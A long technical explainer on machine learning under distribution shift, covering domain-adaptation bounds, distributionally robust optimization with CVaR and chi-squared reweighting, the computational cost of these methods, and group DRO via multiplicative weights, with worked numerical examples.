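# Learning with Guarantees under Distribution Shift: What Robustness Costs in Computation

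## What a guarantee under distribution shift is, and how its cost is counted

A machine learning model fits patterns in one body of data and then makes predictions on another. Distribution shift means that the two differ, for example because the patients are at a new hospital, the photographs come from a different camera, or the storms are stronger than any in the records. People usually check how well a model handles shift by testing it on some new data. Researchers in a smaller field instead prove theorems that limit the error on every test distribution of a stated kind, including ones nobody has sampled yet. These guarantees tend to require a lot of resources, of several kinds that are easy to confuse.

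Weather forecasting gives a clear example of the problem. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the next state of the global atmosphere from the current one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a version of it on weather from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample with a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 and above. On ordinary weather, this version did about as well as one trained on everything. They then tested it on Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm of 2023. Every forecast showed the storm weakening at first and kept its central pressure above 980 hectopascals for five days. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 in these records means below 970. Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were bad. A control version, trained with the same number of samples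 removed at random but the strong cyclones kept, forecast Lee fairly well, so the smaller training set did not cause the failure.

This was a deliberate experiment on one model, and it does not show that AI forecasts fail at extremes in general. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared newer models with the physics-based ensemble of the European forecasting centre ECMWF. The best of them, FGN, gave better probabilistic forecasts of location for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, though it still underestimated peak winds. The newer models look better still on heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that between 39 and 45% of record temperatures in 2022 lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble, against 9 to 17% for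 FGN. But these scores are for past storms and heatwaves, and a guarantee would have to cover future ones.

### What can change

P denotes the training distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and Q denotes the test distribution. Ordinary training uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model in some class with the lowest average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows with the size of the mistake. If Q equals P and the class is not too complex for the amount of data, a low average loss on the training set implies a low expected loss on new data. This inference is no longer justified if Q differs from P.

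In covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule that labels them stays the same. The cyclone experiment is close to a pure case, since the physics that turns today's atmosphere into tomorrow's did not change. The labelling rule can also change, so that the same x comes with a different y. Which kind of shift dominates depends on the field. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) identifies covariate shift as the main kind in computer vision, where people label the same picture the same way everywhere, and changes in the labelling rule as the main kind in tabular data, where important variables are missing. For example, two people with the same age, schooling and occupation can earn quite different incomes in two states because the table has no column for whatever makes the states differ.

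Systems in use often show both kinds of shift at once. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, software that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though each site had tuned the model on its own records. The patients differ between the two sites, and the link between records and disease may differ too, but we can't separate these effects from the thresholds alone.

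A change in the labelling rule is hard to measure even in principle. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training distribution does not determine a labelling rule outside the region that training inputs cover. When test inputs fall outside that region, the usual measure of how much the rule changed can take any value. Chen and Xia instead compare labels at nearby pairs of training and test inputs, but this requires labels from both distributions, which are often unavailable.

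### The worst-case objective

One response to not knowing Q is to prepare for many of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ(θ; x, y) is the model's loss on the example (x, y), and E with subscript Q is the average over examples drawn from Q. The uncertainty set U is the collection of test distributions against which the guarantee should hold. For a given θ, the worst-case risk is the largest average loss under any Q in U. Choosing θ to make this risk as small as possible is called distributionally robust optimization, or DRO. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

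Suppose two models read road signs. Model A has an average loss of 0.1 by day and 0.5 at night; model B has 0.2 at all hours. The training data are 90% daytime, so A averages 0.14 and B averages 0.20, and ERM picks A. Now let U contain every mixture with up to half of the images taken at night. The worst case for A is 0.30 and for B it is still 0.20, so DRO picks B. If U allowed only up to 20% night images, A's worst case would be 0.18 and DRO would pick A. The two models have the same worst case when the limit is 25%.

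Most modern uncertainty sets contain every distribution within some distance r of the training data, and as r shrinks to zero the problem turns back into ERM. A small r may leave the real test distribution outside the set, while a large r gives more protection but a more conservative solution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses this trade-off in detail. The training data cannot determine the right r, because that depends on how far the future test distribution will be from the training data. If the real test distribution Q lies outside the set U, the theorem does not apply to it.

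### Why some assumption about test labels is unavoidable

Sometimes the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, such as scans from the new hospital that no doctor has read. Domain adaptation is the study of this setting, and its classical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Take a class H of classifiers with two possible labels. Then for every h in H

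$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \mathrm{disc}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

where err is the share of inputs that h gets wrong. For the discrepancy, disc(P, Q), take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on test inputs with how often they disagree on training inputs; the discrepancy is the largest such gap over all pairs. It involves no labels. The joint error λ is the lowest value of err_P(h) + err_Q(h) that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small when one classifier would have served on both distributions.

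To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on test inputs. Replacing test inputs with training inputs changes that rate by at most disc(P, Q). On training inputs, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

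The discrepancy can be estimated from unlabelled samples, but λ cannot in general be estimated without test labels, as Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. A cleverer algorithm would not make λ unnecessary, as an example with two possible inputs, a and b, shows. All training examples are at a and have label 0, and all test inputs are at b, whose true label may be 0 or 1. The learner receives the same data in either case, so it makes the same prediction for b (or flips the same coin), and its error rates in the two cases add up to 1. In at least one case, then, its error rate is at least 1/2. More data of this kind or a faster computer would not help. The example satisfies covariate shift, because in each case a single fixed rule labels both points.

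In this example, if H contains all four ways of labelling the two points, λ is 0 but the discrepancy is 1, so the bound is vacuous. If H contains only the two constant classifiers, the discrepancy is 0 because they disagree everywhere under both distributions. Then λ is 0 if b has label 0 and 1 if b has label 1, and the learner cannot tell from the data which label b has.

Learning can also fail when training and test inputs lie close together, unlike a and b. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) puts training inputs on the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and test inputs on the even multiples, so that the two sets interleave. For classifiers that cut the line at a threshold, the discrepancy shrinks with the step, but the labels on the even points can still be anything. The paper uses constructions like this to prove that, for any algorithm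 without test labels, covariate shift with a small discrepancy does not suffice, and neither does covariate shift with a small λ. A small discrepancy and a small λ together do suffice. The paper also examines the popular remedy of reweighting the training examples to resemble the test inputs. It constructs two tasks with identical training data and identical test inputs, and shows that reweighting drives the test error from 1 towards 0 on one task and does the reverse on the other.

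So a guarantee without test labels always rests on an assumption about those labels that we cannot confirm from the data, such as that λ is small or that an uncertainty set contains Q. Good work in this area states the assumption openly.

### Samples, computation, accuracy

A guarantee can be expensive in data. The discrepancy in the classical bound is an ideal quantity, and estimating it from m unlabelled inputs on each side adds an error term of

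$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. A halfspace is a classifier that labels a point by the side of a flat boundary on which it lies. For halfspaces on 100 features d is 101, and with 100,000 inputs on each side and δ = 0.05 the term comes to about 0.63. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, that is close to no information. Ten million inputs bring it down to about 0.07.

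A guarantee can also reduce accuracy when no shift occurs. In the road-sign example, model B's protection at night came with 0.06 more average loss on the training distribution. Similarly, a bound that allows for shift can be looser than an ordinary one when there is no shift. Let opt be the lowest error of any classifier in H and set Q equal to P. The discrepancy vanishes, but λ counts the best classifier's error twice, so a near-optimal h gets a bound of about 3·opt, where ordinary learning theory gives opt plus a small ε. If opt is 5%, the bounds are about 15% and 5%, even though the classifier may be the same.

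An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. As Roughgarden (2020) explains in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, unless P = NP, which most experts think is false, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem either gives wrong answers or takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. ERM is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. Computing the discrepancy is no easier, because it amounts to finding the best classifier for telling training inputs from test inputs. Known methods take exponential time even for halfspaces, which is one reason later work looked for faster tests of shift.

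An oracle is a subroutine whose running time the analysis does not count. An oracle-efficient learner makes only polynomially many calls to an oracle that solves ERM, and the rest of its computation is fast. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known method for abstaining on unfamiliar inputs that works under extreme shift but needs such an oracle, even when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. In practice, people replace the oracle with gradient descent. This often works, but the theorem assumes that the oracle finds the true minimum, and there is no general proof that gradient descent does.

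Another kind of hardness result concerns how an algorithm may use its data. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm never handles single examples. It requests averages, such as the share of training examples with a positive third feature and label 1, and receives each answer to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent fits this description, and so do many other standard methods. An SQ lower bound is a proof that every such algorithm needs either an enormous number of queries or a tolerance so fine that estimating the averages would take an enormous sample. It does not rule out an algorithm that exploits individual examples in some other way. (Other hardness proofs rest on unproved assumptions, not all of them equally secure.)

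A hardness result applies to one exact formulation of a problem, and a small change in the error target can make the problem tractable. Learning halfspaces is an example. With noisy labels and d features that follow a bell curve, an SQ algorithm needs time of about d to the power 1/ε², up to a constant in the exponent, to reach error opt + ε. Halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. But polynomial time is enough to reach error (1 + μ)·opt + ε for any fixed positive μ, as Stavropoulos recounts. If opt is 5% and μ is 0.01, relaxing the target from 5% + ε to 5.05% + ε is enough to make the problem tractable.

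NP-hardness means that every algorithm has some difficult instances, but typical instances may still be easy. *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015) points out that an NP-hard problem may have algorithms that quickly solve every instance anyone is likely to meet. Roughgarden's best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, which routinely solves problems with millions of variables, although contrived inputs from 1972 force it to take exponential time. Neural network training also once looked hopeless because it is hard in the worst case. "Worst case" has two meanings in this subject. The worst-case risk is a given model's highest risk over a set of test distributions, and a careful user may well want protection against all of them. Worst-case hardness concerns all the learning problems one might pose, though most users have only one to solve.

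### Attacks and certificates

Finding the worst Q in U, or the worst small change to a single image, is a hard maximization problem, so in practice people bound the worst-case loss from below and above. An attack is a search for something that makes the model fail. If it finds a distribution on which the loss is 0.3, the worst-case loss is at least 0.3. If it finds nothing, the worst-case loss may still be high, because the search may have missed a bad distribution. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) calls the inference from "the attack failed" to "the model is robust" invalid, because a failed search does not prove a claim about every input.

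A certificate is a computed, provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Complete verifiers are designed to find the exact worst case, which can take exponential time. Incomplete verifiers replace the network with a looser mathematical description that is easier to maximize over. They run on larger networks but may fail to certify a model that is safe.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then changes its answer on 400 of them. Its empirical robust accuracy is 60%, which means its true robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a verifier certifies 450 of the images, the certified accuracy is 45%, and the true figure is at least that. On the other 150 images, the attack failed but the verifier couldn't prove that the model was robust. A stronger attack or a tighter verifier would narrow this gap without any change to the model, so comparing one model's certified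 accuracy with another's empirical robust accuracy gives only weak evidence of which is safer.

Bounds on shifted data can be just as loose. Under covariate shift, Gokavarapu and colleagues bound the test loss by the training loss plus r times L, where r limits how far the inputs may move on average and L is a proven limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. If r is 0.1 and L is 2, the bound adds 0.2 to the training loss. If L is 50 instead, it adds 5, so for a loss that never exceeds 1 the bound is correct but useless.

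Anyone evaluating a robust learner should ask what its theorem guarantees, and whether the guarantee covers every distribution in the uncertainty set or only the attacks someone has tried. They should also ask which assumptions the theorem needs and whether anyone can check them without test labels. Finally, they should ask how many samples and how much computing time the learner needs, how much accuracy it loses on unshifted data, and how large a model or dataset it has been run on.

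## Training against the worst reweighting of the data

One way to build the uncertainty set for DRO is to allow only reweighted versions of the training data. Picture an adversary who looks at the model's loss ℓᵢ(θ) on each of the n training examples and then chooses weights q₁, ..., qₙ, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The learner picks θ to keep the weighted loss low whatever the adversary does:

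$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q \in U}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

If U contains only the equal weights 1/n, this is ERM. If U contains all possible weights, the adversary puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss. Practical choices of U lie between these extremes.

This adversary can make rare examples common but cannot add new ones. The reduced training set in the cyclone experiment had no strong cyclones, so no reweighting of it resembles a season with a Category 5 storm. Wasserstein uncertainty sets, which belong with adversarial training, also let the adversary move the examples. Restricting the adversary to reweighting makes training faster, and for convex losses it takes only modestly more computation than ERM.

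### Two limits on the weights

Capping every weight at 1/(αn), for some fraction α, gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The adversary maximizes the weighted loss by giving the full cap to the examples with the highest losses until the weights add up to 1, so the worst-case risk is the mean loss of the worst fraction α of the data. This risk is also an upper bound on the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the training set, because averaging over such a subgroup gives each member a weight of at most 1/(αn). Training with CVaR doesn't require knowing in advance which subgroup matters, whereas methods for known groups need a group label on every training example.

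Finding CVaR looks like a problem in n unknown weights, but it reduces to a problem in one unknown. Write (a)₊ for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. For any number η and any permitted weights,

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;=\; \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta)\ \le\ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+$$

The equality holds because the weights add up to 1. The inequality drops the negative terms and replaces every remaining weight with its cap. So the right-hand side is at least CVaR for every η. The two sides are equal when η is the lowest loss in the tail and the adversary plays the worst weights. Therefore

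$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;=\; \min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+\Big\}$$

Suppose ten examples have losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0. Their mean is 0.6. With α = 0.3, the tail contains the three largest losses, whose mean is 1.4. In the one-variable formula, η = 0 gives 6.0/3 = 2.0, η = 0.8 gives 0.8 + (0.6 + 1.2)/3 = 1.4, and η = 1.4 gives 1.4 + 0.6/3 = 1.6. The minimum is 1.4, which matches the tail mean, and every η from 0.5 to 0.8 attains it.

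The χ² uncertainty set limits the total deviation from equal weights instead of capping each weight:

$$D(q) \;=\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (n q_i - 1)^2\ \le\ \rho$$

As long as ρ is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses. The ten losses above have a mean and standard deviation of 0.6, so for ρ = 0.5 the worst-case risk is 1.2. The adversary gives weight 1/3 to the loss of 2.0 and 1/60 to each loss of 0.1. Equal weights on a fraction α of the data have D = (1/α − 1)/2, so ρ = 0.5 covers every subgroup with at least half the data. Covering every subgroup of 10% requires ρ = 4.5.

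A common variant drops the limit ρ and subtracts a penalty λD(q) from the adversary's score. This version has a one-variable dual too:

$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta + \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+^2\Big\}$$

Adding λρ and also minimizing over λ gives the version with a hard limit. Losses above η enter quadratically here but linearly in CVaR.

### What a gradient costs

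The gradient of the worst-case risk is the sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by its worst-case weight. With CVaR, an example's weight depends on whether its loss is among the worst αn, so computing even one weight exactly requires all n losses. *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) points out that sampling examples at random therefore does not avoid this requirement. In ERM, by contrast, every weight is 1/n, so a small random batch gives the right gradient on average.

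Computing the worst-case weights within each batch is a simple shortcut, but it gives an estimate of the CVaR that is biased low. For the same ten losses with α = 0.3, the true CVaR is 1.4. With batches of one example, each batch's CVaR is just that example's loss, so the average over all batches is 0.6 and the method reduces to ERM. With batches of three, drawn with replacement, each batch's CVaR is its largest loss, which averages about 1.11. The estimates are too low because the dual formula minimizes over η. The full dataset has a single η, and choosing a separate η for each batch can lower the average but never raise it.

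It also suggests a way to avoid the bias by treating η as a parameter and running stochastic gradient descent on θ and η together. The objective is then a plain average, so batch gradients are unbiased. But they are noisy, because only examples with loss above η contribute to the gradient in θ, and each contribution is multiplied by 1/α.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, accept the bias of the batch method and prove upper bounds on it. For losses between 0 and B and a batch of b examples, the bias for CVaR is at most of order B/√(αb). For the χ² penalty it is at most of order B²/(λb), which shrinks faster as b grows. If B = 1 and α = 0.1, then ignoring constants, limiting the CVaR bias to 0.05 requires a batch of about 4,000. That may be a large batch, but the required size does not depend on the size of the dataset.

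Their second estimator has the same average as a very large batch at a small fraction of the cost. It works in steps:

1. Compute the batch gradient on a small base batch of b₀ examples.
2. Draw a random level J, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on up to a maximum, and sample 2ᴶ·b₀ examples.
3. Compute the batch gradient on that whole sample, and subtract the average of the batch gradients on its two halves.
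4. Divide the difference by the probability of the level drawn, and add it to the base gradient.

The difference in step 3 estimates how much the answer changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely the high levels occur, so the average correction equals the full change from the base batch to the largest one. With b₀ = 10 and ten levels, the estimator has the same average as the estimate from a batch of 10,240, but it uses 110 examples per step on average.

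### Convex losses

If every ℓᵢ is convex in θ, then so is the worst-case risk, and gradient methods can approach the true minimum. Levy and colleagues count how many single-example gradients it takes to get within ε of that minimum. They assume that the losses and their slopes are bounded and that θ ranges over a bounded region. ERM needs on the order of 1/ε² gradients. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the robust versions need the following numbers:

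| Objective | Gradients that suffice | Gradients that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | 1/(αε²) | 1/(αε²) |
| χ² with penalty λ | 1/(λε²) | 1/(λε²) |
| χ² with hard limit ρ | ρ/ε³ | ρ/ε² |

The bounds don't depend on the number of training examples or parameters. CVaR takes 1/α times as much computation as ERM, so protecting every subgroup of 10% takes about ten times as much. The lower bound for CVaR comes from two data distributions built from coins that land heads with probability close to α. Each distribution has a different best θ, but a learner with too few samples can't tell which one it faces. Because the bound is on the number of samples, a faster algorithm wouldn't get around it. For the hard χ² limit, the upper and lower bounds in the 2020 paper differ by a factor of 1/ε.

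In experiments by Levy and colleagues, simple mini-batches worked better than the multilevel estimator. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, for digit recognition and for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Batches larger than 10 had little bias in nearly every case, far less than the theory allows for. The multilevel estimator was so noisy that, with the χ² penalty, it never came within 2% of the optimum during the runs. On ImageNet with the same penalty, batches of 5,000 reached that level in 16.5 minutes on four processors, compared with 380 minutes for exact gradients.

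On digit data that mixed 60,000 handwritten images with 600 typed ones, DRO cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5 to 27% while barely harming average performance. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 4 points but lowered average accuracy by about 1. DRO improved the logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, more than it improved accuracy.

When the work grows as 1/ε², each further decimal digit of precision multiplies it by 100. Drago, the algorithm of Mehta and colleagues, avoids this by storing a loss, a weight and a gradient for every training example and refreshing them one block at a time. A step takes on the order of n + bd operations, where n is the number of examples, b the block size and d the number of parameters, compared with nd for an exact gradient. With 8,000 examples, 270 parameters and blocks of 30, that is about 16,000 operations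 against 2.2 million. The number of steps grows only with log(1/ε), so going from a precision of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ doubles the steps, whereas a 1/ε² rate would multiply them by 10,000.

This fast rate requires convex, smooth losses and penalties on both the parameters and the weights. The bound again depends on the dataset size n, and it gets worse as the penalty on the weights shrinks and the adversary grows stronger. On a regression dataset with 6,553 examples, Drago reduced the gap to the optimum to 10⁻⁷ of its starting value within one second, while an older method that stores gradients reached 10⁻². On a text-classification task with 8,000 examples, Drago got close to 10⁻⁵ in four seconds, a gap 100 to 1,000 times smaller than its rivals reached. No dataset in the main tests had more than 8,000 examples. This precision is probably more than the data can support, because the sampling error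 from 8,000 examples is far larger than 10⁻⁵.

### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and the guarantee of getting close to the best worst-case risk disappears. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-Convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove what remains for the penalized version. Let ψ be the function that defines the penalty, for example ψ(t) = ½(t − 1)² for χ², and let ψ*(s) be the maximum over t of st − ψ(t). The objective in dual form is

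$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\ \Big\{\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \psi^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i(\theta)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big) + \eta\Big\}$$

The theorem has these conditions:

- Each loss ℓᵢ changes at a rate of at most G as θ moves, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L.
- The slope of ψ* changes at a rate of at most M.
- At every θ, the variance of the loss across examples is at most σ².

Even then, the combined objective is not smooth in the usual sense, because raising an example's loss also raises the weight on its gradient. But η alone determines how severe this problem is. The slope of the objective in η measures how far the average weight is from 1, and when that slope is small, the curvature and gradient noise in θ are both limited. The algorithm therefore alternates, first updating η and then taking a step of capped length in θ.

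It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradients to reach an ε-stationary point, a θ at which the gradient of the worst-case risk has length at most ε. A variant that reuses earlier gradients needs on the order of 1/ε³. Neither count depends on n. The first matches the standard rate for ordinary non-convex training, so the adversary does not change the exponent. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) finds the same for a DRO problem with several objectives at once. But ε now bounds the length of a gradient rather than the distance from the optimum, and a stationary point can be a poor local minimum or a saddle point with a high worst-case risk.

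The conditions also rule out plain CVaR, because its dual has a kink at η. A smoothed version satisfies them, and Levy and colleagues show that smoothing of strength λ lowers the objective by at most λ·log(1/α), or about 0.023 for λ = 0.01 and α = 0.1. The assumption on L excludes the popular ReLU networks, which also have kinks. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments, a regression with 34 features and a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network, because neither involves training the network itself. *Large-Scale Non-Convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a hard limit on the weights instead of a penalty, and it also reaches only a stationary point.

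The worst-case risk of any network can still be measured after training, by sorting its losses on a held-out sample and averaging the largest fraction α of them. This takes one pass over the sample and requires no assumptions about training. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the bias bound above implies that with 100,000 held-out examples and α = 0.1, the estimate is too low by at most about 0.01 on average, ignoring constants. With a margin added for sampling error, the estimate becomes a certificate against every reweighting under the cap. But nobody can tell whether a different θ would have had a much lower worst-case risk.

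Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, tried to make DRO fit the way people train networks. Their optimizer, ALSO, updates the parameters with Adam, the standard adaptive method. It multiplies each example's weight by a factor that grows with its recent loss, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The weights move gradually towards the worst case over many steps. Updating c weights adds on the order of c simple operations per step, far fewer than computing a network's gradient requires.

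The paper proves convergence to a stationary point with total computation of order 1/ε⁴, but the constants matter. With a separate weight for each of n examples, the paper's bound on the gradient noise grows as n², and the theorem's batch size grows with it, far past the size of the dataset. The theorem therefore does not explain why the experiments worked, since they used ordinary batches.

On 14 tabular datasets, many of them with a real shift between training and test data, ALSO had the best mean score on 11. Its improvement over AdamW, a standard version of Adam, was small. On the eight regression datasets, the improvement was always less than 3% of the error, and on most it was less than half a percent. Drago did worse than AdamW on 13 of the 14 datasets, which is perhaps unsurprising because it was designed for convex problems. The batch method of Levy and colleagues performed about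 as well as AdamW. These results suggest that gentle reweighting can help in practice, but the scores are averages over a test set, so they do not measure the worst-case risk that DRO is supposed to reduce.

### When reweighting does nothing, or does harm

Large networks can often fit every training example, including examples with random labels. If every training loss is zero, every weighted sum of the losses is zero too. CVaR is then 0 for every α, the χ² risk is 0 for every ρ, and any model that fits the data perfectly is a solution of both ERM and DRO. Logarithmic losses never reach exactly zero, but once all of them are below 0.001, no adversary can push the weighted loss above 0.001, even if the model fails on half of the new examples from some rare subgroup. The objective is therefore close to zero both for a model that has learned the subgroup and for one that has memorized its few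 training examples.

This is a serious objection to using DRO on a large network and training it to the end. It has less force when something prevents a perfect fit, such as strong regularization, early stopping or a small model. In the ImageNet experiment above, only a regularized linear layer was trained, and reweighting did change the outcome. Training only that layer also made the convex theory applicable again, although the layer's input features came from ordinary training without DRO. Another remedy is to choose the weights from losses on held-out data, which do not vanish when the model memorizes its training set. A single pass over a very large dataset has the same benefit, because each example's loss is computed before the model has trained on it. The results for ALSO show that reweighting can change what a real network learns, but they involve noisy regression targets, which are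 hard to fit exactly, so they don't settle whether reweighting also affects networks that fit all their training data.

Avoiding the perfect fit makes DRO sensitive to wrong labels. A good model that has not memorized its data will have its highest losses on the mislabeled examples, so the adversary will put the weight there. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong in a task with two classes, and the inputs don't indicate which ones. For inputs that belong to the first class, ERM with logarithmic loss learns to predict that class with probability 0.99. Under CVaR with α = 0.05, the wrong labels make up a fifth of the tail, and the best prediction drops to 0.8. At α = 0.02 they make up half of it, and the best prediction is 0.5, which is useless. Inherently random outcomes have the same effect as wrong labels.

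No choice of α fixes this in general, because the loss alone cannot distinguish a rare example from a wrong one. A larger α dilutes the errors but leaves small subgroups unprotected. Feoktistov and colleagues warn that exact worst-case weights may overfit outliers, and that early in training a high loss may only mean the model has not learned much yet. Their slow, penalized updates reduce both effects but do not remove them. Weighting whole groups helps more when the groups are known, since a few wrong labels barely change a large group's average loss. Filtering out corrupted examples beforehand is a separate line of work with its own guarantees. *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies arbitrary label noise and a worst-case mixture of groups together, for a single-neuron model.

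## Training for the worst-off group

If every training example has a group label, such as the hospital, language or age band it came from, the adversary can reweight whole groups instead of single examples. Let D₁, ..., D_k be the distributions of the k groups, and let L_i(h) be the expected loss of a classifier h on group i. The aim is a predictor whose loss on every group is at most OPT + ε, where

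$$\mathrm{OPT} \;=\; \min_{h \in H}\ \max_{1 \le i \le k}\ L_i(h)$$

is the best worst-group loss that any single classifier in the class H achieves. Learning theorists call this problem multi-distribution learning, and deep learning researchers call it group DRO.

A model's loss on a mixture of the k groups is never higher than its loss on the worst group in the mixture, so the uncertainty set contains every such mixture. If a model has an error of at most 10% at each of five hospitals, its error stays at or below 10% whatever share of the patients each hospital later has. A sixth hospital with different patients is outside the set. Training a separate model for each group would avoid compromise between them, but no group would benefit from the others' data, and choosing the right model would require knowing the group at prediction time.

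### A game between a learner and an adversary

The standard algorithm plays a game over T rounds. The adversary holds a weight for each group, and the learner answers with a classifier:

1. The adversary starts with equal weights, 1/k for each group.
2. In round t, the learner calls an ERM oracle to find a classifier hᵗ with nearly the lowest loss on the mixture of groups given by the current weights wᵗ.
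3. The adversary estimates the loss rᵢᵗ of hᵗ on each group from fresh samples.
4. The adversary multiplies each weight by an exponential of that loss, with a small step size η, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$w_i^{t+1} \;=\; \frac{w_i^t\, e^{\eta r_i^t}}{\sum_j w_j^t\, e^{\eta r_j^t}}$$

5. After the last round, the output is a randomized predictor. For each new input it draws one of h¹, ..., hᵀ at random and uses that classifier's label.

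The update in step 4 is the multiplicative-weights rule, also known as Hedge. With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.1 and 0.5, and η = 0.5, one update moves the weights from 50/50 to about 45/55.

Two inequalities explain why this works, leaving aside sampling error:

$$\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_i(h^t)\ \le\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_i w_i^t L_i(h^t) + \frac{\log k}{\eta T} + \eta\ \le\ \mathrm{OPT} + \frac{\log k}{\eta T} + \eta$$

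The left side is the randomized predictor's loss on its worst group. The first inequality is the known guarantee for Hedge that, over many rounds, the adversary does almost as well as if it had put all its weight on the worst group from the start. The second holds because hᵗ is the best classifier for the mixture wᵗ, and the classifier that achieves OPT has a loss of at most OPT on any mixture. With η of order ε and T of order log(k)/ε², the extra terms add up to about ε.

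Drawing a new training set in every round wastes data. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps one growing pool and adds to it only when some group's weight has at least doubled since the last addition. The pool size is then about (d + k)/ε², where d is the VC dimension of H, times the sum of each group's highest weight over the course of the game. The proof shows that this sum grows only as a power of a logarithm, although it could be as large as k if every group held nearly all the weight at some point. Roughly, a group's weight needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to climb from 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight groups can hold 1/8 at the same time. Since the game lasts only about log(k)/ε² rounds, few groups ever reach 1/4. A more delicate version of the argument handles smaller weights.

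The algorithm therefore needs about (d + k)/ε² samples in total, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learner restricted to returning one fixed classifier from H may need on the order of dk/ε². For d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Task | Samples | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One group | d/ε² | 400,000 |
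| k groups, randomized predictor | (d + k)/ε² | 420,000 |
| k groups, one classifier from H | dk/ε² | 20 million |

Adding 49 more groups increases the data requirement by only 5% if the predictor can be randomized, but if it must be a single member of H, training needs as much data as learning every group separately.

These formulas show how the need for data grows, but they don't predict actual sample sizes, because nobody chose their constants for practical use. With the constants in the published algorithm and a 5% chance of failure, the example needs about 55 million ERM calls and more than 300 trillion samples. The lower bound for a single classifier has a constant of 1/240,000, so it guarantees only that the example needs at least about 83 samples, and strictly it applies only when ε is below 0.01.

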